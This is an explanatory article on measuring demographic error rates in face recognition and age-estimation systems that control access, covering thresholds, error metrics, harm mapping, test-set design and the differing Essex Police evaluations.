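# Measuring error rates by demographic group in AI systems that control access

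## How a gatekeeping classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A gatekeeping classifier is an AI system whose output determines whether a person is let through or is refused, stopped or checked further. At a shop till, it may estimate from a camera image whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. On a sign-up page, it may compare a selfie with a passport photo. Police may use one on a street to compare passing faces with a list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of such software, describes age-estimation programs as possible gatekeepers for alcohol sales and mature content online.

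All these systems make mistakes, and some make far more on one group than on another. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten, and in some cases by a factor of more than a hundred. Those algorithms are now out of date, but the NIST researchers' method of counting errors is still used. It takes some care to follow because the standard terms mean different things for different kinds of gatekeeping system.

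### Scores and thresholds

The software first computes a number for the person, called the score. In an age check, the score is an age in years; in face recognition, it measures how alike two faces are. The system then compares the score with a cut-off, called the threshold. The operator has already decided what happens when a score falls on either side of it.

No threshold sorts everyone correctly, because the scores of people who should pass overlap with the scores of people who should not. For example, some 17-year-olds look 26, and two photos of one man taken ten years apart may be less alike than photos of two brothers. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

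*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reports tests of the Cognitec face-search software behind the UK's Police National Database, using about 180,000 reference photos. At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned the right person in 91.9% of searches for people who were in the database and returned nobody in searches for people who were not. At 0.80, the rate of correct identifications rose to 99.0%, and the software returned someone in 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the database. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raised correct identifications by only 0.8 points, to 99.8%, but raised false ones by about 30 points, to 32.6%.

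These threshold values apply only to one product. Other software scales its scores differently, so an auditor cannot compare two systems by their thresholds, even if both are set at 0.8.

Scores can also differ between groups. Grother and colleagues, borrowing terms from US Department of Homeland Security researchers, distinguish differences in scores from differences in outcomes. One group's photos may produce slightly lower similarity scores than another's, but this affects people only when some of those scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Most systems apply a single fixed threshold to everyone, so a gap between groups can be wide at one setting and invisible at another. Evaluations therefore need to report both kinds of error for each group at the threshold in use.

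### Estimating an age

Age-estimation software takes one photo and estimates the person's age in years. Its developers train it on photos of people whose ages they know. It does not identify anyone, and the operator can delete the photo afterwards.

The usual summary of its quality is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between estimated and true age. For N photos,

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|.

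The vertical bars discard the direction of the error, which matters at a gate. Software that always guesses three years too high lets children through, while software that always guesses three years too low holds up adults, but both have an MAE of three years.

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, call mean absolute error (MAE) inappropriate for age verification for this reason, and the August 2025 update of their results supports this. On photos from US immigration offices, one algorithm from Neurotechnology and one from ROC had the same MAE, 3.2 years, for people aged 18 to 24. But the Neurotechnology algorithm judged 15.7% of boys aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older, while the ROC algorithm did so for 1.3%.

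The threshold determines which age estimates count as errors. Operators usually set it above the legal age, at a "challenge age" such as 25 for a legal age of 18, and send anyone estimated to be younger to a fallback check, such as showing an identity card. A false positive is then a person under the legal age whose estimate reaches the challenge age, and a false negative is a person over the legal age whose estimate falls below it.

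Hanaoka and colleagues tested Cognitec's age estimator with a legal age of 18. Raising the challenge age from 22 to 28 cut their weighted average of false positives from 3.0% to 0.1%, but raised the weighted average of false negatives among adults from 7.7% to 20.2%.

Hanaoka and colleagues count it as an error whenever a "challenge 25" rule delays an adult, since the rule exists only because the age estimates are imperfect. They reject the objection that a 20-year-old should expect to show a card under this rule and that the software has therefore made no error. Their approach seems right for an audit, because the 20-year-old was entitled to buy the wine.

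### Matching one person to one photo

One-to-one matching checks whether two photos show the same person. A neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and a second program compares the two vectors to produce a similarity score. A score at or above the threshold counts as a match.

Testers measure the two errors on separate piles of photo pairs:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold.
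- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photos of one person that score below it.

A false match lets an impostor in, while a false non-match rejects the rightful owner of the passport or phone, who can often get in by trying again. According to Grother and colleagues, operators typically aim for a false match rate between one in a million and one in a hundred.

Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of people reaching the gate who should be stopped. At some doors, the base rate is close to zero. Grother and colleagues point out that where impostors almost never try to get in, only the false negative rate matters much in practice.

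### Searching a face against a list

A search compares one face with many. The list may hold banned gamblers, wanted suspects or missing people, and the system raises an alert if any face on it scores high enough. Two rates describe the result:

- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are on the list that return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not on the list that still return someone from it.

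The FPIR depends on the length of the list as well as the threshold, since every added face is another chance of an accidental resemblance. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of software for scanning crowds, the FPIR was about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 faces on the list and about 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. The laboratory calculated both figures from a run with 180,000 faces, using the approximation that a small FPIR is proportional to the length of the list. Only three test subjects set off a false alert in that run, so both estimates are based on very few events.

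A false positive in such a search may lead police to stop a passer-by, while a false positive in an age check lets a child buy alcohol. Both are called false positives because "positive" means only that the score reached the threshold, which grants access in some systems and denies it in others.

| Task | False positive | False negative | Effect of a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | A minor seems old enough: wrongful pass | An adult seems too young: wrongful block | More wrongful blocks |
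| One-to-one match | An impostor seems to be the owner: wrongful pass | The owner seems to be someone else: wrongful block | More wrongful blocks |
| Watchlist search | An unlisted person seems to be on the list: wrongful block | A listed person raises no alert: wrongful pass | More wrongful passes |

A wrongful block here is any refusal, stop or further check imposed on someone entitled to pass. A wrongful pass lets through someone the gate should have stopped or checked.

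A false positive can have opposite effects even within one technique. An office door that opens for any enrolled employee also runs a search, and a false positive there lets a stranger in. The trade publication Biometric Update describes the reverse case for matching, in which a person truthfully says they have never registered, but the system finds a false match and the registration fails.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

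In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people go through an age check, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The same threshold applies to everyone. In each group, 10% of people are under age, which is the base rate.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who pass | 702 | 153 | 855 |
| Adults blocked (wrongful block) | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| Minors blocked | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| Minors who pass (wrongful pass) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
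| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 950 of 1,000 people, so a seller could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. The rate for each type of error is the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who could have. In group A, the system wrongly blocked 18 of 720 adults, or 2.5%. In group B, it wrongly blocked 27 of 180, or 15%, which is six times the rate in group A. The wrongful pass rate is 5% in both groups (4 of 80 minors in group A and 1 of 20 in group B), so a report that gave only that rate would show no difference between them.

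Overall accuracy hides the gap between the groups for two reasons. First, group B is small, so its errors have little effect on the total. If it made up only 50 of the 1,000 people and each group's error rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise to about 96.7% without any improvement for group B. Second, accuracy depends on the base rate. Because 90% of the people here are adults, a gate that stopped no one would be right 90% of the time.

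The rate for group B as a whole may be an average of very different rates within the group. Suppose its 180 adults are 90 women and 90 men, and 24 of the 27 wrongful blocks fall on the women. The women's rate is then 26.7% and the men's is 3.3%, not far from group A's. Women in group B are a subgroup, a set of people defined by one or more traits. An audit that checked only one trait at a time would understate how often the system wrongly blocks them.

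Grother and colleagues prefer to report miss rates rather than hit rates because readers treat all percentages in the high nineties as much the same. A fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% looks trivial, but it means twice as many searches fail. Police have begun to say something similar to the public. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, an account of how the force tests its crowd-scanning software, explains that no single figure can express accuracy and gives TPIR and FPIR as the two measures.

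### When the system returns no answer

The software may produce no score because it finds no face in the picture or because the picture is too poor to use. For age estimation, NIST reports the share of images without an estimate as the failure-to-process rate.

Most algorithms in the August 2025 results produced an estimate for nearly every photo, but some did not. Hanaoka and colleagues found that an algorithm by the developer Jumio produced no estimate for 4.3% of border-crossing photos of people aged 18 to 24, roughly 10,000 images. Border officers take these photos with a webcam, and the person's head is often at an angle. The same algorithm failed on 0.2% of the better-lit office photos. The MAE excludes photos without an estimate, so an algorithm that produces no estimate for difficult faces can look more accurate than one that does.

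When the software returns no age estimate for an adult at a till, that adult has to show an ID card, just like an adult the software turned down, so both cases count as wrongful blocks. If 18 of the 27 blocked adults in group B never received a score, a tester who drops them finds 9 wrongful blocks among the remaining 162 adults, or 5.6%. The tester then reports a gap of about two to one with group A, although the gap is six to one when all the blocked adults are counted.

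In face recognition, the common practice is to count a failure as a score of zero. Grother and colleagues do this, which raises the false non-match rate and lowers the false match rate. They consider it correct when cooperative people want the system to recognise them, but wrong when someone may spoil a photo on purpose to avoid recognition, as in visa fraud. In those cases, they argue, staff should investigate a failure as they would an alarm.

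The National Physical Laboratory likewise treated each failure in its Cognitec test as a search that returned nobody. It recorded one failure in 3,513 searches for people in the database, but only after its staff had manually marked the eye positions in 28 photos with odd results, including some where the software had not found the eyes. Police investigators can make the same correction, but nobody is there to make it at an unattended gate.

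## Deciding which errors to measure and who is harmed by them

An audit of a classifier that controls access starts by listing everyone the system can affect. For each person, the auditor records what an error would do to them, how long the effect would last and how they could undo it. The auditor then chooses which error rates to measure. An auditor who chooses the rates first is likely to count errors only for the person the classifier assesses, but an error sometimes harms someone else instead.

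### Who an error can reach

In a retrospective police search, an officer compares a still of an unknown suspect with a database of custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory notes in its evaluation of the Cognitec software that a false match directly affects someone in the database, who may now come under investigation, rather than the unknown suspect. Evaluators usually calculate false positive rates by the demographic group of the person in the still, so these rates are only an indirect guide to who is harmed, although most false candidates belong to that same group.

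The laboratory therefore also calculated each group's share of the candidates ranked first. It used searches for people who were not in the database and reweighted them to match police arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.7, only 13% of these searches returned anyone. Multiplying each group's share by 13% gives the rates in the last row.

| | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests | 1% | 69% |
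| Wrong top candidates per 100 searches, no threshold | 4 | 47 |
| Wrong top candidates per 100 searches, threshold 0.7 | about 1.2 | about 3.8 |

The threshold reduced wrong candidates about twelvefold for white men but only about threefold for Black women. These figures are artificial because the test database held roughly equal numbers of photos from six groups, and a real one would contain far fewer Black women. The laboratory also found that the mix of people the police search for can affect the outcome more than any bias in the software, so an auditor needs to know that mix.

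In its Corsight report, the National Physical Laboratory describes three classes of people affected by live recognition. Passers-by who are not on the watchlist may set off a false alert. Listed people who walk past may be more or less likely to be recognised depending on their group. Listed people who are somewhere else may be logged as present because a stranger triggered an alert against their photo.

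These classes differ greatly in size. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) cites figures for 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The cameras processed the faces of 1,707,194 people, while the average watchlist had 15,537 entries. Positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, or about nine people per deployment, so nearly everyone on the list was elsewhere or went by unnoticed. Given these numbers, it is reasonable for the laboratory to concentrate on passers-by, but the absent people on the watchlist are the least likely to learn of an error and contest it.

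The three classes leave out people whom the police or a shop put on the list by mistake. When the camera recognises such a person, a test would count the match as a success because the software worked correctly. Only a check of the list itself can find the mistake.

In an age check, a child who wrongly passes is unlikely to complain, so an operator who relies on complaints will hear almost entirely from adults. An adult who wrongly fails can complete the fallback check in a minute if they have a driving licence, but one who owns no identity document is effectively refused, and the same thing may happen on the next visit.

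Equal error rates can hide unequal harm. Suppose an age check wrongly turns away 10% of adults in each of two groups. Of those turned away, 2% in the first group and 20% in the second have no document to show instead. The error rates are identical, but 0.2% of adults in the first group and 2% in the second leave without their purchase. An auditor should measure the rate of these final refusals as well as the software's error rate.

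### Harms on record

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected repeat shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, staff acting on false matches confronted customers, threw some of them out and searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The regulator noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid had also installed the system mostly in non-white neighbourhoods, so people there were scanned more often and faced more errors per scan. A laboratory test of the software could not have measured this difference in how often people were scanned.

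On 23 February 2024, a police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother. The brother had been accused of seriously injuring Thompson and was on the watchlist because of an arrest warrant for breach of bail. Holgate and Farbey's judgment records that officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. A passport photo on his phone helped to establish who he was. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that supports him, says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos.

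The Metropolitan Police paid Thompson a settlement on his original claim. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the force's revised policy, arguing that it left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras. The High Court dismissed that challenge on 21 April 2026, and Big Brother Watch announced that Thompson would seek to appeal. The ruling is of little use to an auditor because the judges considered whether the policy was clear enough to count as law, not how often the system misidentifies Black Londoners. On race, they heard "no developed or meaningful challenge". The stop itself is more useful because it points to the close relatives of people on a watchlist, a group that no demographic table lists.

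Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail after a retrospective face recognition search linked her to a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports the account in her legal complaint. Someone had used a fake identity card in the frauds, and an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photo through face recognition software, which returned Lipps's social media photo. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant, and police arrested her in July 2025. She had never been to North Dakota, and she differed from the woman in the surveillance footage in build, features and tattoos. She was released on Christmas Eve, after bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Part of her detention in Tennessee also involved alleged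 probation violations from an unrelated earlier matter, so the face match may not account for all of it.

Lipps lost her home, her car and other belongings, according to the complaint. Her lawsuit seeks $10 million and was still at an early stage in September 2026. Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, reports that she still has panic attacks and distrusts strangers. Fargo's police chief admitted errors in March 2026 and apologised to the community, but not to her. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but her lawyer was still asking for a statement that she had no part in the fraud. The force has tightened its rules with a temporary directive that requires a commander's approval for each case and allows only state or federal bodies to run facial recognition searches, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology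 is now under review* (2026).

A failed match can also do lasting damage when the check controls whether someone can earn a living, rather than whether they can unlock a phone. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Britain, lost access to the app in 2021. He said its selfie checks had repeatedly failed to recognise him. He brought a discrimination claim with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and Uber settled it with a payment in March 2024. Uber denied that automated face verification was the reason he lost access. The case never reached a full hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the software worked less well for Black couriers.

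These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. The Federation of American Scientists lists at least nine documented US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people, although Lipps is white. Nobody knows how many searches police ran in that time, or how many other wrongful arrests never came to light. The cases are better evidence of how much harm an error can cause and why. Thompson's ordeal lasted minutes and Lipps's lasted months, largely because someone compared the match with other evidence sooner in Thompson's case. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The officer who reviews a match is therefore part of the system, and an audit that covers only the software's output will miss much of what determines the harm.

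### Is it unfair to be found more often?

The errors discussed so far are mistakes about individuals, but a British dispute concerns people whom the software identifies correctly. In a street test for Essex Police, University of Cambridge researchers found that the force's crowd-scanning software recognised Black participants on a watchlist significantly more often than others, which they wrote "raises questions about fairness". Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. Essex Police, who paused their deployments over the findings, replied that false alerts had been "the central national concern" and that neither of two studies had found these disproportionate.

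There is a good case for putting false alerts first, because a passer-by whom officers stop in error has done nothing to justify it, while a wanted person has no right to go unrecognised. The National Physical Laboratory similarly holds that a false alert generally matters more to the person concerned than a missed identification, because it may send an officer to them.

The police reply is a weaker reason to set the other gap aside. Its factual premise is open to question, since four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, in a sample that was one-quarter Black, and the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. The force also treats missed offenders as an error that matters. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised the force against a threshold above 55 because the software might then miss dangerous offenders. If missed offenders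 matter when the force sets the threshold, it also matters whether the misses are spread evenly across groups. In the laboratory's test at a threshold of 55, the software missed 5.7% of Black men's passes and 13.5% of white men's, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

Essex Police also reviewed their past deployments and found no disparity after an alert, intervention or arrest. The review cannot rule out a disparity in missed matches, because it starts with alerts and so omits listed people whom the camera failed to recognise.

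Bland's argument must rest on equal treatment, because one could object that everyone the software correctly finds was already on the list and has lost nothing. If a police force looked for wanted people only in streets where mostly Black people lived, each arrest might be lawful, but the choice of streets would still be unfair. Software that overlooks more of one group has a milder version of the same effect. This seems a sound reason to count the gap as a harm, even though no single arrest is a mistake.

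Being recognised more often can help or harm a group, depending on why its members are on the watchlist. Essex watchlists also include missing people and people at risk, who may get help if the software recognises them. If it recognises Black men best, a missing white man is less likely to be found than a missing Black man. An auditor should therefore report correct identifications separately for people the police want to arrest and people they want to protect. The demographic makeup of the list matters too, because a higher recognition rate leads to more extra arrests in a group that makes up much of the list. Essex Police do not routinely collect demographic data on their watchlists, so this effect is hard to measure.

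For a street watchlist, then, evaluators should give priority to false alerts but still report unequal recognition across demographic groups. Improving recognition for the people the software misses is a better remedy than lowering the threshold for everyone, which would cause more false alerts.

### Harm tables for an age gate and a shop watchlist

An auditor can put all this into a table before asking for any test data. The first example is a supermarket self-checkout that sells alcohol, with a legal age of 18 and a challenge age of 25. The wrongful pass rate among minors deserves the most weight because nobody can reverse the error. For adults, a final refusal matters more than a delay.

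| Person affected | Error and effect | How long it lasts | How they can undo it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child under 18 | Looks 25 or older to the software and buys alcohol | The effects of drinking may outlast the day | They cannot | Share of minors who pass, by age and group |
| Adult carrying identification | Looks under 25, or gets no estimate, and waits for staff | Minutes, perhaps at every visit | Show the document | Share of adults blocked, by group |
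| Adult without identification | Same error, but staff refuse the sale | Until they obtain a document | Nothing works at the till | Share of adults blocked who also fail the fallback check, by group |

The second example is a shop that scans customers against a list of suspected thieves. The auditor first measures the false positive identification rate for each demographic group of shoppers and for each branch, since Rite Aid's errors were not spread evenly across its stores. To find out which people on the list are wrongly logged, the auditor then has to sort the same false alerts by the listed person's group.

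| Person affected | Error and effect | How long it lasts | How they can undo it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper not on the list | Resembles a listed face; staff follow, search or eject them | Minutes, or much longer if staff ban them | Persuade staff on the spot, if staff explain the reason | False positive identification rate, by group and branch |
| Shopper listed by mistake | The software recognises them correctly; staff stop them | Every visit until the shop deletes the entry | Ask for deletion, if they learn of the entry | Share of list entries without good evidence, by group |
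| Listed person who stayed away | A stranger's false alert puts them in the log | As long as the shop keeps the record | Prove they were elsewhere, if they hear of it | False alerts, by the listed person's group |
| Staff and other customers | A listed thief enters unnoticed and may steal or threaten | Varies with the incident | They cannot | Share of listed people missed, by group |

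## Choosing the test people, the images and the groups

An error rate applies only to the people, images and groups the auditor chose for the test. An auditor who chooses any of these badly may miss a gap between groups that exists when the system is in use, or report one that the test created.

### Gender Shades

The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese developer Face++, that classify the person in a photo as male or female. Light-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of test faces and 86% of another. A program could therefore do badly on darker-skinned women with little effect on its overall score.

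Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how skin reacts to sunlight, and a dermatologist settled the final labels. They then merged the scale's six skin types into "lighter" and "darker" and split each by sex. Each of the four groups held between 21% and 30% of the portraits.

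The programs misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. To check whether differences in photo quality between the African and Nordic parliaments explained this gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, and the gap persisted.

The developers responded quickly. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of these women, and Kairos's, also new to the audit, misclassified 22.5%. Developers seem to have mostly fixed the errors that had been measured and published.

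None of these programs identifies individuals, yet people often cite the results as evidence about face recognition. In an article on police face searches, Policing Insight mentions a fortyfold difference in error rates for darker-skinned women from an unnamed 2018 study, almost certainly *Gender Shades*. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, the Essex Police document on crowd-scanning cameras, lists Buolamwini and Gebru among the relevant studies of ethnic bias. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a paper on how well humans recognise blurry faces, points out that two of the early bias studies tested gender classification, which is a different task from face recognition. *Gender Shades* is good evidence for balancing a test set and checking combinations of traits, but it doesn't measure how often a watchlist camera will flag the wrong person.

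### Ethnicity, country of birth or skin tone

The National Physical Laboratory groups its test people by the ethnicity they report, using the Metropolitan Police's codes. These categories line up with British census and arrest figures, so an auditor can work out how many people in each group an error rate would affect. They are also close to the categories someone would use in a discrimination claim. But they are coarse. The laboratory's "Asian" group combines people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi backgrounds with people from anywhere else in Asia, so the group's average would understate a fault that affected only one of these populations.

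NIST has far more photographs but knows less about the people in them. Its visa, immigration and border photos are often labelled with country of birth but not ethnicity, so Grother and colleagues used the country as a stand-in. This works tolerably for countries where most people share similar ancestry, but badly for Britain or the United States, where a woman born in London to Nigerian parents would count only as British. The large collection is still useful because measuring a false match rate of one in a million takes an enormous number of comparisons, and nobody can recruit enough volunteers for that.

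Skin tone is the most direct of the three measures for testing whether cameras handle dark skin badly. But NIST does not infer it from photos, because the colour of a face in a picture also depends on the lighting, the exposure and the camera. If a camera underexposes some faces, a tester who judges skin tone from the pictures may label those people as darker than they are, and then blame dark skin for errors caused by underexposure.

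Skin tone would not explain every difference in error rates. Grother and colleagues found high false positive rates for people born in East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and a scale from light to dark would not group those populations together.

The argument for measuring skin tone anyway is that dark skin reflects less light, so a badly set camera may record less detail from it. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues tested eleven commercial systems on volunteers. They used photos taken under controlled conditions to estimate how much light each volunteer's skin reflected. This measure predicted the systems' speed and accuracy better than the volunteers' self-described race did, and the size of the effect depended on the camera. An auditor who recorded only ethnicity could find such a gap but would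 have trouble tracing it to the camera, which is often the cheapest part to fix.

An auditor who recruits volunteers should ask for their ethnicity and also measure their skin tone, either with an instrument or under fixed lighting. An auditor who has only old photos should not try to estimate skin tone from them.

### The dataset behind the British police tests

The National Physical Laboratory (2023) assembled its Equitability Study Dataset to test software from the Japanese company NEC for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It later tested Corsight's software on the same dataset.

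The 401 test people were aged 12 to 76, with a median age of 30. Most were recruited from agencies that supply actors and extras, and the under-18s were volunteers from the police cadets. A photographer took a custody-style portrait of each person indoors, under even light, and these portraits went on the watchlist.

To test whether the software would confuse the test people with strangers, the laboratory added about 180,000 custody photos of about 116,000 other people. It balanced the photos by sex and ethnicity, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of female or male and Asian, Black or white. Most false matches are between people in the same group, and real watchlists are not balanced, so false alert rates by group may differ in real use.

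The video comes from five real police deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Each recruit walked past the cameras about ten times among the ordinary crowd, for a total of 3,988 passes, and staff scanned a barcode on the recruit's badge for each pass. The barcode log allowed the National Physical Laboratory to count passes in which the software never found a face as misses.

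The recording lets the laboratory test two products on the same faces, which a live trial can't do. It also limits the test to the conditions of 2022, which made recognition easier. The watchlist portraits were taken on the same day as the video, whereas Jennings acknowledges that police photos may be several years old. The weather was bright, and the laboratory told recruits not to look down at their phones as they approached. It did allow sunhats and sunglasses, and several people wore them.

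Another weakness is that the test did not spread the ethnic groups evenly over the filming days. At a threshold of 55, the Corsight software recognised 84% of passes on the worst day and 93% on the best, and more Black recruits attended on the best day than on any other. The laboratory acknowledges that this contributed to the differences it measured between ethnic groups.

The dataset is also a weak guide to error rates for people of mixed or other ethnicity. Only 24 recruits described themselves this way, and the laboratory gives no separate results for them. It chose to analyse the Asian, Black and white groups because they are the largest in the population and in arrest records. With only 24 people it had little choice, because their average would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way if their results varied as much as everyone else's. Recruiting 100 of them would have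 reduced that uncertainty. The balanced custody photos include no such group, so the dataset is an even weaker guide to false alerts for these people.

### Why Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory got different results

Essex Police commissioned two tests of their Corsight software. The National Physical Laboratory found that, at a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of listed people as they passed. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the software recognised 50.7% in the University of Cambridge test. The Cambridge researchers also found a statistically significant difference in correct matches between ethnic groups, but the laboratory did not.

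Essex Police have published the Cambridge report, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey's *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026), on their website. Jennings describes the test as a broad replication of the laboratory's earlier work on NEC's software, designed to reproduce the conditions of a real deployment.

| | National Physical Laboratory | University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
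| Test people | 401 recruits from extras agencies and the police cadets | 188 actors |
| Passes or observations | 3,988 | 2,251 |
| Place and date | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 | Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| Cameras | Recorded video from two cameras at each site | Live cameras on Essex Police vans |
| Watchlist | About 180,000 custody photos plus same-day portraits | Length not in Jennings's summary; Essex lists average about 2,000 |
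| Software | Corsight Apollo 4 | Corsight, version not in Jennings's summary |
| Recognised at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |

The mix of people cannot explain the difference in recognition rates. Every sex, age and ethnic group that the laboratory analysed had a rate between 86% and 94%, so no mixture of those groups could average 51%. The length of the watchlist can't explain the difference either. A longer list makes a correct match slightly harder, because a stranger may score higher than the right person, but the laboratory got its higher rate with a list about 90 times as long as a typical Essex one.

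A change of software is harder to rule out. Two versions may scale their scores differently, so 55 might not mean the same thing in both tests. Corsight did change its algorithm in response to the Cambridge findings. But according to Jennings's timetable, the laboratory ran its tests in May 2025, and Essex Police seem to have received the Cambridge report some months later. If those dates are right, Corsight made those changes too late to raise the laboratory's score, although it could have released another update between February and May.

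That leaves the images, which seem the most likely cause. A van camera in Chelmsford in February probably had less light than a camera on Oxford Street in July. It may also have stood at a different height or distance, and people cover more of their faces in winter. The Cambridge researchers studied whether obstructed faces were linked to the gaps between groups. If the actors' watchlist photos were older or of lower quality than the laboratory's same-day portraits, that would have lowered the scores too. But the laboratory test still scored 84% on its worst day, so ordinary variation between sunny streets is not enough to explain the difference. Either something about the Essex set-up must have been much worse, or several smaller differences added up.

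A real deployment provides a little evidence for the same conclusion. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, Essex Police replayed the footage at a threshold of 40. According to Jennings, the software flagged the same five people as on the day, one of them wrongly, and four more who appeared to be on the watchlist. If all four were on it, the live system had caught only four of the eight listed people whom the software could recognise at 40. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised recognition only from 89% to 95%. But officers could not confirm the four extra matches, and some or all of them may have been wrong. The laboratory's false alert rates at 40 imply between about one and eight false alerts for a crowd and watchlist of that size, depending on the crowd's ethnic mix.

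The two tests disagree less about ethnicity than the word "significant" suggests. Both found that the software recognised Black men best. In the laboratory's test, it recognised 90.8% of Black people's passes and 87.6% of white people's, a gap of about three points. Jennings puts the Cambridge gap at about ten points. *Algorithm bias halts Essex police facial recognition trial* (2026) reports that Black participants were 31% more likely to be identified than white ones, which would mean a gap closer to fourteen points if about half of all participants were recognised.

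A gap of ten points and a gap of three can come from the same difference in scores. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and one group's curve sits a quarter of a standard deviation higher. When the software recognises 50% of the lower-scoring group, it recognises about 60% of the other. If better conditions raise the first figure to 89%, the second rises to about 93%. The difference in scores is the same, but far fewer people now score close to the threshold, so the gap in recognition rates shrinks from ten points to four. That is close to the gap the laboratory measured, and a gap that small could easily be statistically insignificant in a test of 401 people.

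This calculation is hypothetical and does not prove that both teams measured the same thing. But software with a modest ethnic difference in its scores would look nearly even in good light and clearly uneven in bad light, so the results can be explained without assuming that one system was biased and the other fair.

The county's data ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either result and suggested that the two teams meet to work out why the results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). Essex Police says it then talked to the supplier, the committee and the police chief scientific adviser, but it doesn't mention a meeting between the teams. The obvious experiment would be to run footage from Chelmsford through the software version that the laboratory tested, with same-day portraits on the watchlist. If recognition stayed near 50%, the footage would be the problem,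 while a sharp rise would mean the problem was the earlier software or the earlier photos.

Until someone does this, the Cambridge figure is the better guide to how Essex's cameras performed in early 2025, because the researchers tested the cameras the force used. The laboratory's figure is more useful to a force choosing between products. Essex Police say they favoured neither study, and that they also based their confidence in a threshold of 55 on the chief scientific adviser's advice and their review of past deployments. But of the two studies, only the laboratory's found no significant ethnic gap in correct matches at that threshold, and it tested its recruits in London and Cardiff, not Essex.

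### The pause and the restart

Essex Police stopped using the cameras after a deployment on 26 August 2025. The public learned this only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that critics had already attacked the force in May 2025 because its equality assessment relied on tests of other companies' software. Biometric Update traces the assessment's recommended threshold of 0.6 to the laboratory's evaluation of NEC's software.

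The force has given more than one reason for stopping deployments. In its summary of the two studies, it says it paused because of the Cambridge findings. Jennings also lists a pause among the responses to Cambridge, but writes that deployments stopped on 26 August after three false alerts in nine days. Both may be true if the false alerts triggered the pause and the Cambridge findings prolonged it.

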